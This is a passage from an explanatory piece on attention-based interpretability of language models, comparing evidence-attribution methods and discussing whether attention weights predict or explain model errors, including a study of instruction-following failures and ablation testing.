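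### Predicting an error without explaining it

Jevidence finds the evidence more often than leave-one-out even when the model answers wrongly. In one test, Cheng and colleagues asked models to judge a proposed answer to a question about a financial report. Replacing the right value with a wrong one or the letter x hardly affected Jevidence but made leave-one-out much worse at finding the evidence.

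This makes Jevidence good at showing a person where to check an answer, but it doesn't explain the model's mistake. If a model answers 9064 and Jevidence highlights the sentence with the correct answer, 4821, a reader learns where to look but not why the model chose 9064. Leave-one-out might instead highlight the sentence with 9064, which would fail to find the evidence but better explain the error.

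Low answer attention can also predict errors without causing them, as when a badly encoded question lowers both attention and accuracy. To use low answer attention as a warning, a researcher needs only to show that it predicts errors on new examples. The doubts about value vectors and alternative weights don't undermine that result, but they do matter for claims that a shift in attention caused the errors.

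Attention weights can also be unrelated to what the model does. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word. When the model was most inclined to use the word, the average attention weight on its mention in the instruction was 0.011 if the model used it anyway and 0.012 if it obeyed. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These averages cover all heads, so a few heads could still differ, but the averages alone neither predict nor explain the failures.

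*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends using attention patterns to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by removing parts of the model. For example, if a model answers 9064, high attention to the rival statement suggests that the statement misled it. Removing the statement would test this, and blocking attention to it in the suspected heads would test whether those heads carried its influence.
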